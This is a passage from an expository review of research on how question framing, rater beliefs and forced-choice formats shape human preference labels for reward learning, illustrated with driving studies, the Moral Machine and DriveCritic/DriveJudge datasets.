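*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) changed the instruction and the algorithm's assumption together. Twelve people compared simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. The researchers told participants these aims and showed them three good movements. In some conditions, before the comparisons began, they also named the one aim the robot was unsure about, and the algorithm then assumed that each choice depended only on that aim.

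Naming the aim significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons, and participants found the comparisons easier. The improvement was larger when the algorithm also started with no assumption about how much the uncertain aim mattered. Because the instruction changed both what people attended to and how the algorithm interpreted their answers, the study doesn't show how much each change contributed.

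Narrow instructions also limit what the algorithm can learn. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when the robot was unsure about only one aim, naming that aim helped over the first few comparisons, but the advantage later declined. The answers showed how the robot should treat that aim but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named aim, and another preferred to balance the aims herself. Similarly, if researchers told raters to judge only a car's distance from a cyclist, the labels would show that more room is better but not how much delay a wider pass is worth.

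### Does the question change the preference itself?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the reward behind it, and their surveys offer some support for this. People trained in the delivery game rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, on a seven-point scale where 7 meant "always agreed". Those trained to judge by partial return averaged 4.2, and those trained to judge by regret averaged 6.3. The partial-return group followed its rule about 75% of the time despite agreeing with it only moderately, so people can apply a rule without adopting it as their own view.

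The researchers also considered whether their methods had simply taught people more about the rewards in the game. They reasoned that a group with a better understanding would fit every model best, whereas in the main experiments each group fitted its own target model best. The follow-up with tunnels did not show this pattern. The group that answered the "start with" question fitted both change in expected return and regret better than the other groups did. This unintended shift towards regret may have occurred because the question helped people to think the game through, or because the two models are too similar in that game to separate.

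A stronger objection is that the delivery game made the distinction easy to maintain. Raters had learned that a coin is worth 1 and a sheep is worth −50, so a new question had little chance to change those values. Nobody gives raters of real driving a value for passing a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare, and some may form an opinion only when the question prompts them to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers slight evidence of this from language models. It reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harm of two pairs of prompts, each pair having the same meaning but different wording. Average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points out of 100, although the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. The survey varied the prompts and kept the question fixed, so it bears on driving questions only indirectly.

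Researchers could test the distinction on driving clips by randomly assigning raters to the outcome question or the decision question and fitting each group's answers with the matching formula. If the question changes only how people express a preference, both fits should give a metre of clearance the same value relative to a second of delay. If the values differ, either the question has changed what raters want or one of the formulas is wrong. Asking both groups afterwards which car they would rather ride in would help separate these explanations, because a change in what raters want should also affect their answers to this question.

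The two questions can also complement each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that outcome judgements show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while decision judgements show that buying a ticket is unwise. If a car overtakes on a blind bend, outcome labels would show that arriving sooner is better than crashing, and decision labels that the time saved was not worth the risk. An algorithm can combine the two kinds of label only if the database records which question each rater answered.

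## Do raters' beliefs about the car change their choices?

The regret model assumes that the car will drive perfectly after a clip ends. A rater who has just watched the car scrape two kerbs may expect more mistakes, and may choose the clip that leaves the car more room for error. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters' preferences depend on how capable they think the machine is. They examine whether these beliefs change people's choices, and which beliefs raters should hold for their labels to produce a good policy.

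### The path along the cliff

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the argument with a path along a cliff edge, which is the best route for a perfect driver but disastrous for a clumsy one. Two raters could agree exactly on how bad a fall is and how much a short trip is worth, and still disagree about the path because they assume different levels of driving skill.

In an invented version, the edge path is worth 10 if the car completes it, a detour inland is worth 6, and a fall is worth −40. If the car falls with probability p, the edge path is worth 10 − 50p on average, so it beats the detour only when p is below 8%. The table shows what the Bradley–Terry formula gives for these average values.

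| Chance of a fall, as the rater sees it | Value of the edge path | Value of the detour | How often she chooses the edge path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 98% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 6 | 82% |
| 8% | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 27% |
| 20% | 0 | 6 | 0.2% |

The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues works on this principle. It replaces the perfect driver of the regret model with the driver the rater has in mind. Let Q_b(s, a) be the total future reward that she expects if the car takes action a in state s and then drives as she believes it will. In the simplest case, where each clip shows one action from the same state, the model is

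P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_b(s, a_A) − Q_b(s, a_B))))

A rater who believes that the car drives perfectly has Q_b equal to Q\*, which gives the regret model again.

The same thing can happen at a pedestrian crossing. In one clip, a car brakes from 50 km/h and stops 2 metres short of the line. In another, a car stops 10 metres short. If the cars always react as promptly as they did in the clips, the first stop is fine and wastes less time. If they sometimes react half a second late, they travel another 7 metres before braking, so the first car would end up 5 metres past the line, while the second would still stop 3 metres short. A rater can't tell from a clip of one good stop how often the car reacts late.

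An algorithm that ignores raters' beliefs can learn the wrong reward even from careful answers. Suppose the raters think the car has a 20% chance of falling, so they nearly always choose the detour, but the algorithm assumes they expect perfect driving. It can then fit their choices only by penalizing being near the edge, which makes the edge path worth 6 less than the detour, when a perfect driver would gain 4 by taking it. A later version of the car with better steering would still avoid the edge, because its reward would still include the penalty that came from the raters' doubts about the earlier car.

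Mixing raters with different beliefs hides the problem. If half of them think the car never falls and half think it falls 20% of the time, the edge path gets 49% of the votes. The fitted gap between the two routes is then almost zero, although no rater thinks they are close. The database doesn't record how much each rater trusted the car, so this is an example of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

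### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the return that the trained policy loses because of raters' mistaken beliefs:

lost return ≤ d / (1 − γ)

Here d is the mismatch, in units of reward, between the raters' beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs, and γ is the discount factor. With d = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.5/0.05 = 10. If γ rises to 0.99, the limit rises to 50. Like Cheng and colleagues' limit on reward errors, this limit adds up a small loss repeated at every step.

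A car will rarely lose that much, because most driving doesn't take place at a cliff edge. If a loss of 0.5 occurred at a random tenth of the steps, the expected total would be 1. But the formula covers only the loss from wrong beliefs, and too few labels, random slips or incomplete training would add to that loss. A designer would also struggle to calculate d, because it depends on what the raters believe and what the car will be able to do after training, and neither is known when the raters start work.

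Dandekar and colleagues used simulations on a 7-by-7 grid to measure how a rater's mistaken beliefs about an agent affect the agent's score. They varied the agent's *action noise*, the chance that it makes a different move from the one it chose, and separately varied the noise that the simulated rater assumed. At three of the four levels of real noise, the agent scored best when the rater assumed the correct level. The exception was a real noise of 0.1, where the agent scored 3.11 with labels from a rater who assumed no noise and 1.47 with labels from a rater who assumed 0.1.

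The theory does not predict this exception. If the rater's belief is ideal, d is zero and the policy should lose nothing, but here it scored at least 1.64 below what the same agent could reach. Something outside the theorem, such as a limited number of labels or chance differences between training runs, probably caused the shortfall. At low noise, such errors can evidently matter more than a slightly optimistic belief. The simulations are still evidence against always telling raters to assume perfect driving, but they don't show that matching raters' beliefs to the car is always worth the effort.

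Another way to deal with a clumsy car is to keep raters' beliefs out of the labels by having raters judge only outcomes. Beliefs about the car's ability matter when raters judge decisions, or when they judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. Raters judging only outcomes would rank a completed edge path above the detour, and the detour above a fall. Training in a simulator would then account for how often the car falls, because the reward model would penalize each fall. But this approach makes training depend more on the reward for a fall, which comparisons measure badly, and it requires a simulator in which the car is as clumsy as it is on the road.

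### A video before the questions

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One group first watched a video of safe driving, a second watched unsafe driving, and a control group watched neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair containing a faster drive and a more cautious one. If the belief-based model is right, people who think the car is capable should be more willing to choose the faster drive.

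The researchers collected responses from 259 people, of which 146 were usable, and analysed 46 per group. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and checks whether the groups' ranks differ, gave p = 0.033. The groups that saw the safe and unsafe videos differed from each other (p = 0.015), but neither differed significantly from the control group.

The difference was moderate, with a *Cliff's delta* of 0.31. This statistic compares every member of one group with every member of the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. Without ties, a value of 0.31 means that the answers of two people drawn at random, one from each group, would differ in the expected direction about 66% of the time and in the opposite direction 34% of the time. With 46 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.24 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere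 from slight to large.

The control group's results don't show whether the safe video made people bolder, the unsafe video made them more cautious, or both. If the control group's true average lay halfway between those of the other two groups, each video would have an effect of about 0.15. A study of this size would detect an effect that small only about a quarter of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 220 people per group. The study also doesn't show what raters believe about a car when nobody has told them anything about it, as is usual when researchers collect labels.

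### How far the priming result can be trusted

Dandekar and colleagues averaged each person's answers before comparing the groups. This loses information about which pairs of clips the videos affected, but it means that 46 people count as 46 observations, unlike in the wording experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

They also kept only the answers in which people were very confident. This is reasonable, because an unsure answer to a near-tie may not reflect a real preference and could change tomorrow with or without a video. But a video might also change how confident people feel. If the unsafe video made people unsure about faster drives they would otherwise have chosen, the filter would remove those answers and make the group look more cautious than it was. In a standard dataset, which keeps unsure answers, the effect of beliefs could be smaller, because guesses dilute it, or larger,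 because a belief can more easily tip a close choice.

The loss of 113 of the 259 participants raises a similar concern. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but they stayed comparable only if the videos did not affect whose data were usable.

Even if the difference is real, it may not come from beliefs about this particular car. Watching unsafe driving could make people more wary of all driving for a few minutes, much as the rater-state hypothesis predicts for people who have just seen distressing material. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show another group the same unsafe driving but tell them it came from an older car no longer in use. If those participants became just as cautious, mood would be the better explanation. A company collecting labels could correct a wrong belief by giving raters accurate information, but might need to give them a break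 if the cause is a passing mood.

Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trained a car on these labels. Cliff's delta alone can't show how much the learned reward would have changed, because that also depends on how much people vary. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a delta of 0.31 corresponds to a difference of 0.56 standard deviations between the groups. If people's rates of choosing the faster drive have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the groups would differ by about 6 points. A change of that size, from 47% to 53% of votes, moves the Bradley–Terry gap by about 0.24. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the groups would differ by about 14 points, and a change from 43% to 57% moves the gap by about 0.56. Either change could reverse the order of two nearly tied legal driving styles, but would not make the reward favour a crash. Every clip showed legal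 driving, so the study does not test whether raters' beliefs can lead them to excuse plainly dangerous behaviour.

### The driver people think they are

Two earlier studies looked at other beliefs that affect how people judge driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) asked whether people want a car to copy their own style. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. At a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same manoeuvres, driven in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own.

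The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs. To disguise it, Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and the order of the manoeuvres, and smoothed out the sideways wobbles that had let people in a pilot study recognise their own driving. The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers used features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions to measure how defensive each style was.

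On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), though they usually thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style. One student, riding in a car that reproduced their own driving, remarked that it left more room than they would have.

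The preference for defensive driving varied across tasks and students. Basu and colleagues found a significant difference on only two of the four tasks. On another task, in which the car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Six of the 15 preferred their own style on every task. The p-value also overstates the evidence, because it was calculated as if about 60 preferences from 15 people were independent. The simulator didn't move, so the students could not feel hard braking or a sharp turn.

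*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses this finding to argue for learning a driving reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A car that copied how these students drove would often have driven too aggressively for them. The finding also matters for questions like the one in the *Highway Questions Experiment*, which asks people what they would do if they were the driver. People might answer from a mistaken idea of how they drive. That could be harmless for a car that carries only them, since the students usually wanted the style they thought was their own. But the answers would mislead researchers who used them to predict how those people really drive.

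Basu and colleagues found a gap between how people drive and what they choose as passengers. They had people rate whole rides and did not train a reward model on the ratings. They also did not vary the question, for example by asking some students to judge as passengers and others as cyclists on the same road, so the study does not measure how the framing of a comparison would change raters' labels.

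### A 5% chance of a red light

In the cliff example, the rater misjudges the probability. People may also react strongly to a small probability that they know. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket if the light turned red, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. The amounts made accelerating the better choice on average at 5% and stopping the better choice at 95%.

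They also varied what people knew and how long they had to decide. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it, and some described what had happened to other drivers, for example that 380 cars had accelerated and 19 of them got a red light. People had eight seconds for some questions and unlimited time for others. Most chose to stop in every condition, even when they knew the risk was 5% and had unlimited time. But when one option was much better on average, they picked it 93% of the time.

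To explain the choices, Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both the size of gains and losses and their probabilities. For losses, it replaces a probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When δ is 0.69, a 5% chance is weighted as about 11%. Suppose, for illustration, that the fine for returning the car late were $40. Accelerating would cost an average of $25 (5% of $500), so it would be cheaper than stopping. But a rater who gave that 5% chance a weight of 11% would treat the average cost as about $56, and stopping would look better.

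This model predicted people's choices much better than a standard model at the 5% risk and about equally well at 95%. It has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. But the standard model, which uses the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry, always predicts that the option with the higher average reward will get at least half of the choices, so no setting of its parameters can explain a majority for the other option. An algorithm that used the standard model to learn rewards from these answers would infer that running a red light costs far more than $500, or that stopping costs less than the fine.

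That conclusion might be right. The experiment counts only money, but participants may also have followed the ordinary rule that drivers should stop for a yellow light if they can, or worried about hitting someone. In Kwon and colleagues' fitted model, people overestimate both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. We can't tell from their answers alone whether they had an exaggerated fear of a ticket or a sensible dislike of running red lights. Someone designing a driving reward would want to correct the fear but keep the dislike.

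A second experiment removed the traffic rules. Fifty people chose whether to help a robot build a stable tower of cups worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but most people chose the stable one. They gave up only one point on average for certainty, so this is weak evidence that caution leads people to make large mistakes. As in the driving experiment, people departed from the option with the best average when the options were close in value.

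In both tasks, people chose their own action. Kwon and colleagues used the answers to help a machine predict and work around people, and did not ask anyone to label a car's behaviour under different framings. If raters overweight small risks when they compare clips, their choices would be biased towards caution. Uniform label flips have the opposite effect because they shrink the penalty for a crash, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

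### Informing raters without steering them

If raters' beliefs about the car affect their labels, researchers can influence the labels by changing those beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration, which gives raters an accurate picture of what the machine can do, from manipulation. Their experiment shows that the difference can be small in practice. A short video of safe or unsafe driving was enough to change people's answers, but the two videos could not both fairly represent the same car. A company that wanted its car to drive more briskly could mislead raters by showing them only flawless drives, even if all the footage was genuine.

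Researchers can check their choice of material by asking whether they would still show it to raters if it moved the answers the other way. A test record of how often the car stopped late in its last 1,000 approaches to a crossing passes this check more easily than a selection of videos, because the researchers can fix the record's format before they know the result. They could also ask raters afterwards to estimate how often the car would stop late, and compare the estimates with the record.

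Raters' beliefs about the car can become outdated because training changes how it drives. Raters who judge early clips see a car that drives badly, and their caution may suit that car but not the one that training produces. Even if researchers keep collecting new labels, the early labels stay in the database and still reflect those beliefs. If researchers record which version of the car each rater saw and what they told the rater about it, they can at least compare early labels with later ones on the same clips.

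Raters who have accurate information may still not make the choices a designer considers rational. When Kwon and colleagues told people that the light would turn red 5% of the time, most still stopped. A rater who learns that a car stops late at 2 crossings in 1,000 might similarly reject every brisk approach. Researchers would then have to decide whether she had misjudged the risk or had understood it and found it unacceptable.

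## What happens when raters must pick one of two options?

A rater who dislikes both clips, or has no preference between them, must still pick one if the only options are "left" and "right". She may in effect choose at random, and her choice is counted as a preference. Christiano and colleagues also allowed "tie" and "can't tell", which avoid this problem, though each affects the reward model differently.

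### Ties and abstentions in the loss

For a tie, y is ½ and the cross-entropy loss becomes

loss = −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

This is smallest when P is 50%, so a tie pulls the rewards of the two clips together. A "can't tell" answer has no effect on the gap between them. The table adds both answers to the earlier example, in which the reward model gives clip A a reward 1 higher than the other clip's.

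| Answer | y | Loss | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | Widens it with strength 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 1.31 | Narrows it with strength 0.73 |
| Equal | ½ | 0.81 | Narrows it with strength 0.23 |
| Can't tell | none | none | None |

If a rater chooses between tied options by a fair coin toss, the answers narrow the gap with an average strength of (0.73 − 0.27)/2 = 0.23, the same as a tie. Forcing a choice therefore adds noise but no bias, as long as the toss is fair. After 100 forced answers on a tied pair, the fitted gap would typically be off by about 0.2, while 100 "equal" answers would put it at zero.

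Undecided raters may not choose each option equally often, though. If 60% of them pick the brisker car because it looks more confident, the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in that car's favour.

"Equal" is the wrong answer for a rater who can't see enough to judge. Suppose again that 30 of 100 raters spot the half-hidden cyclist, but that the other 70 now realise the van blocks their view. If those 70 must choose and each flips a fair coin, the slower car gets 65% of the votes and a reward lead of 0.62. If they all pick the quicker car, it gets the higher reward. Answering "equal" gives the same 0.62 as the coin flips. Only "can't tell" leaves the decision to the 30 who saw the cyclist, all of whom prefer the slower car. But this option helps only if raters know that they are missing something. FluidTest, a driving study described in the next section, offered a "Not Sure" answer.

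### How DriveCritic chose and labelled its pairs

The best evidence on close comparisons in driving comes from a dataset that researchers built to find weaknesses in a rule-based score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). EPDMS grades a planned path, usually four seconds long, from 0 to 1. It multiplies penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and running red lights by a weighted average of other measures, such as progress and comfort. The lane-keeping measure drops to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped vehicle.

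In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for recordings in which trained human drivers scored badly on lane keeping or progress. They paired each driver's actual path with an alternative from a large stock of ready-made paths, which gave 5,730 pairs of two kinds:

- In 3,289 pairs, one path strayed from the lane centre and the other kept to its lane but made clearly less progress.
- In 2,441 pairs, the human driver made slow progress, the alternative made clearly more, and both paths had perfect scores on everything else.

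One of the researchers, who had over five years' experience in the field, labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded any that seemed too ambiguous to judge. Nobody else labelled them, so the study has no measure of agreement between raters, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The labeller preferred the human path in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs (92%) but in only 304 of the 503 progress-only pairs (60%).

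Song and colleagues labelled the 4,564 training pairs without human raters. For the lane-keeping pairs, they assumed that the human path was always better. For the progress-only pairs, they used GPT-5, which had matched the labeller on 82% of such pairs in the test set. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, about 12% of the training labels are wrong. The errors in the lane-keeping pairs all favour the human path, so they are a bias.

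EPDMS agreed with the labeller on 41.4% of the test pairs, which is worse than guessing, but Song and colleagues had selected pairs on which they expected it to fail. They also trained a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to choose between the paths. It agreed with the labeller 76.0% of the time, whereas always picking the human path would have scored 78.2%. The model wasn't told which path was the human one, but it could have done well by recognising human-looking paths, without weighing caution against progress.

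The model also had to choose one path from every pair. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths, it chose the same path in only 81.8% of pairs.

### What DriveJudge removed

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the first, judged in *DriveJudge* that many of these pairs were still ambiguous. In their typical example, both paths are safe and differ only slightly in progress: the car creeps forward in one and stands still in the other. They reviewed the pairs by hand and kept only those in which one path was clearly better, for example in safety or progress. This cut the test set by 26%, from 1,166 pairs to 862, and the training set by 21%, from 4,564 to 3,597.

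| Method | All 1,166 test pairs | The 862 remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the human path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic model | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | not reported | 82.8% |

EPDMS gained 15 points although its rules had not changed. The figures for GPT-5 and the classifier are identical in both papers, so Sun and colleagues may have copied them from the earlier one instead of rerunning the tests. They don't report how DriveJudge does on the full test set, so it is unclear how much of its lead depends on the filter.

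Judging by the published numbers, the filter appears to have removed only pairs in which the labeller had preferred the human driver's path. Sun and colleagues tested a measure that prefers whichever path is closer to the human driver's, so it always picks the human path. It agreed with the labels on 70.53% of the remaining pairs, or 608 of 862. The alternative won in the other 254, the same number as in the original test set. If the labels stayed the same, the human path had therefore won in all 304 deleted pairs. The number of progress-only pairs in which the slower, human path had won was also 304.

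The EPDMS results fit this explanation. EPDMS always favours the faster path in a progress-only pair, so it was wrong on all 304 pairs in which the slower path was better. Deleting those pairs would raise its score from 41.4% to 56.0%, close to the reported 56.5%. Sun and colleagues do not describe their filter this way, and the match could be a coincidence. If the filter did remove those pairs, a judge could get every remaining progress-only pair right by always choosing the faster path, because the test no longer contains any in which the slower path was better.

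### Hard pairs and dangerous pairs

Like the automatic filters for suspect labels, a filter for ambiguous pairs can remove cases that matter for safety. Creeping forward and standing still are equally good at an empty junction, but not if a child might step out from behind a parked van. Song and colleagues complain that EPDMS can favour an aggressive path that ignores a stop sign. In such a pair, the faster path could score perfectly on every other rule, and the human driver's slowness would be the only sign of the problem.

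Both paths in each progress-only pair have perfect safety scores, so filtering these pairs can't have removed any collisions that the rules can detect. But it may have removed evidence about when a careful driver holds back, and Sun and colleagues trained DriveJudge on the filtered pairs.

Sun and colleagues had a good reason to delete pairs that looked tied, because if two paths are equally good, agreement with a forced answer measures luck. But they could have kept those pairs and marked them as equal, so that a judge that strongly preferred creeping forward would score lower. A second rater could also have checked whether the deleted pairs were really ties or only looked like ties to one person.

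Sun and colleagues avoided forced comparisons in their own dataset by asking about one drive at a time. Raters watched recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on the rules, and said whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. This produced labels for 33,577 two-second stretches, 15.3% of them failures. Raters could pass two good paths or fail two bad ones, which a forced comparison doesn't allow. But their answers don't show which of two acceptable paths is better.

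### Slightly better or much better

Another option is to let raters say how much better one clip is. The evidence on how graded answers hold up under labelling errors comes from language models, not from driving or robots. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the Bradley–Terry model with an *ordered logit* model, which divides the scale of reward gaps into intervals and gives each interval an answer. The chance of an answer is

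P(answer) = σ(upper limit − gap) − σ(lower limit − gap)

where σ is the logistic curve. Suppose that "equal" covers gaps from −0.5 to 0.5, "slightly better" runs from there to 2, and "much better" covers anything beyond. If the true gap is 1 in favour of A, the model predicts that 27% of raters will call A much better, 35% slightly better, and 20% equal, while 13% will call B slightly better and 5% much better. Training learns the limits from the data along with the rewards.

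An older method turns each grade into a fixed probability, for example 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. This is simple, but it also fixes the size of the gap. For a pair fitted on its own with a 95% label, the gap cannot exceed 2.94, the same limit that a 5% flip rate would impose. In driving, a crash and a light scrape might both get the top grade against a safe stop, and then neither method could be used to determine from those answers alone how much worse the crash was.

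Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons with seven grades, then either moved labels one grade up or down at random or replaced them with random grades. The table shows average accuracy on a standard set of correctly labelled pairs, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Share of labels damaged | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
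| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm, but this is a mild test. A one-grade shift can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but can't reverse a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic, but they are label noise because each is equally likely to go up or down. The test doesn't cover a bias that all raters share, such as overrating the brisker car.

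Random replacement is harsher, but fewer than half of the replaced labels reverse a real preference. Three of the seven grades favour each side, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of the real preferences, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%. Accuracy fell by about 4 and 9 points, respectively. The researchers did not train an ordinary two-option model on the same damaged labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether graded answers tolerate errors better.

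They compared the two kinds of model on undamaged labels. The graded model ranked 282 pairs wrongly and the Bradley–Terry model 433. On the pairs each model got wrong, the graded model was off by 0.5 on average and the Bradley–Terry model by 3.8. The lower number of errors is encouraging, but the difference in their size is hard to interpret because rewards have no natural unit. Training kept the graded model's scale small, so its mistakes could look smaller simply because all its scores were.

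### Crash dilemmas

Dilemmas about whom a car should kill are a small and disputed part of driving safety. Driving safely mostly means avoiding such situations. The dilemmas are relevant here because researchers have argued in detail over how the answer options affected the results.

The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey whose results appeared in *Nature* in 2018. It collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed someone. The characters differed in traits such as age, sex, fitness and social status. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The researchers acknowledged that real cars cannot recognise people or predict deaths with the certainty the dilemmas assumed.

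In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that people appeared to want unequal treatment because of the survey's format. Respondents could not say that the car should treat two people the same, an omission that the Cosmos magazine article *How morally egalitarian are we?* also highlights. When Bigman and Gray added that option, people generally chose it for characteristics such as sex and age.

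Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose 80 of 100 people want the car to ignore age and 20 want it to spare the young. If the 80 are forced to choose and pick at random, on average 60 of the 100 answers will favour the young. The survey would correctly show a leaning towards the young, but it would be wrong to conclude that people want cars to favour the young, since 80 of the 100 want age ignored.

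Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who ran the Moral Machine, replied in the same volume of *Nature* that their website also had an optional page with nine sliders, one for each characteristic. A user could leave the age slider in the middle to say that age should not matter. The researchers described the sliders as essentially Bigman and Gray's method, with a continuous scale instead of three written answers.

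The difference between a slider and a written answer may still matter. Someone who wants equal treatment has to put the slider exactly in the middle, and a small slip would count as a preference. A written answer such as "treat them equally" is easy to choose, but some people may choose it because they think it is the respectable thing to say. The people who agreed to fill in the sliders may also have differed from those who left.

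### A third answer and a time limit

In November 2021, researchers put eight simpler dilemmas to 406 people online and allowed them to answer "no preference". The dilemmas varied only the number of people at risk and the colour of the traffic light. People wanted the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians in 62.5% of cases and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. If they had been forced to choose, the share for swerving could have been anywhere from 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on how the undecided chose. "No preference" was most common when equal numbers of people were in the car and on the road, as one would expect if people chose it because they found the two options equal.

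Participants who had only 15 seconds per dilemma were more likely to choose to swerve. The researchers excluded late answers, so losing the most hesitant people may explain part of the difference. Showing the scene from the car, from the road or from a distance made no clear difference.

The same people then read six descriptions of automated cars and rated how likely they would be to use each one. Their ratings fell when the text moved from technical facts to crashes, and rose when it compared those crashes with the record of human drivers. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, so the effect of each text is hard to separate from the effects of earlier ones. The ratings also measure willingness to use a car, not judgements of how it should drive. Still, like the wording experiments, they show that small changes in presentation can affect the answers.

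### From survey to policy

In *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Thapa, Griffith and Rathore used people's answers to the Moral Machine to train an agent. The agent moves around a small simulated grid with no road or car. A trolley is heading for a group of people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person.

The agent weighs two moral theories with payoffs that the researchers set by hand. Under utilitarianism, it loses one point for each death. Under deontology, a morality of rules, it loses one point for using the switch and none for standing by. To weight the theories, Thapa and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices made in Moral Machine dilemmas with matching numbers of people. They counted a vote to save the larger group as support for utilitarianism and a vote against doing so as support for deontology.

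The agent then chooses an action by a vote between the two theories. Under one of the voting rules, it uses the switch whenever deontology has less than about half of the weight. With weights from the survey, it used the switch every time the larger group had more than one person. With random weights, it stood by in roughly half the cases. Thapa and colleagues conclude that using human preferences brings the agent's decisions closer to people's own. This is close to circular, because they set the weights from those preferences and did not test the agent against new ones.

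Under this voting rule, the agent always takes the action that the majority picks, however narrow the margin. Suppose 30% of people want to save the larger group, 35% want the car to stay on course, and 35% have no preference. If those with no preference each pick by a fair coin toss, staying on course wins by 52.5% to 47.5%, and the agent never uses the switch. If two thirds of them instead pick the larger group because it seems the safer answer, that side gets 53%, and the agent always uses the switch.

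The way the researchers coded the answers also matters, because a vote doesn't show the reason behind it. Someone who voted to stay on course may have believed in a moral rule, or may have disliked both options and picked one. The survey would record the same vote either way, and the agent would treat it as support for deontology. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes an earlier series of studies, by some of the Moral Machine's researchers, in which people said a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally but would rather buy one that put its passengers first. An agent trained on either answer alone would not reflect that conflict. Neither the Moral Machine nor the trolley grid offers braking as an option, though a real driver would try it first.

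## What have human ratings done for driving planners?

Scoring each path separately avoids the forced choices of the dilemmas and path pairs above. Waymo, a robotaxi company, collected such scores for *WOD-E2E*, its 2025 dataset of rare road events. Researchers have since used the scores to compare and train planners.

### How Waymo's raters scored a path

The dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, including some that show a flock of birds in the road and a falling scooter. To find them, Waymo's researchers searched driving logs with automatic rules and AI models, and people then reviewed the results. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 0.1% of the distance, and the reviewers kept about 30% of that.

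In each recording, a rater first chose the critical moment, the earliest point at which the cameras show the event that requires a decision. To avoid a bias from the car's earlier movement, the instructions also told raters to choose a frame in which the car had already begun to respond, for example by braking. But a planner receives the last four seconds of the car's movement as an input, so the start of the response may reveal part of the answer.

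A prediction model then generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software grouped them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and showed the rater a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The rater picked three, including at least one good response. The other two had to show different behaviour, which could be worse.

Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. The deductions added up, and raters could take off more if a path had several faults at once.

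On this schedule, a path that is unsafe but has no other fault scores 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and makes poor progress. A crash would often involve other faults too, and the score would fall to 4 if the car also broke the law and reacted late. Scores can show how bad a crash is better than comparisons can, but fixed deductions therefore lose much of that advantage.

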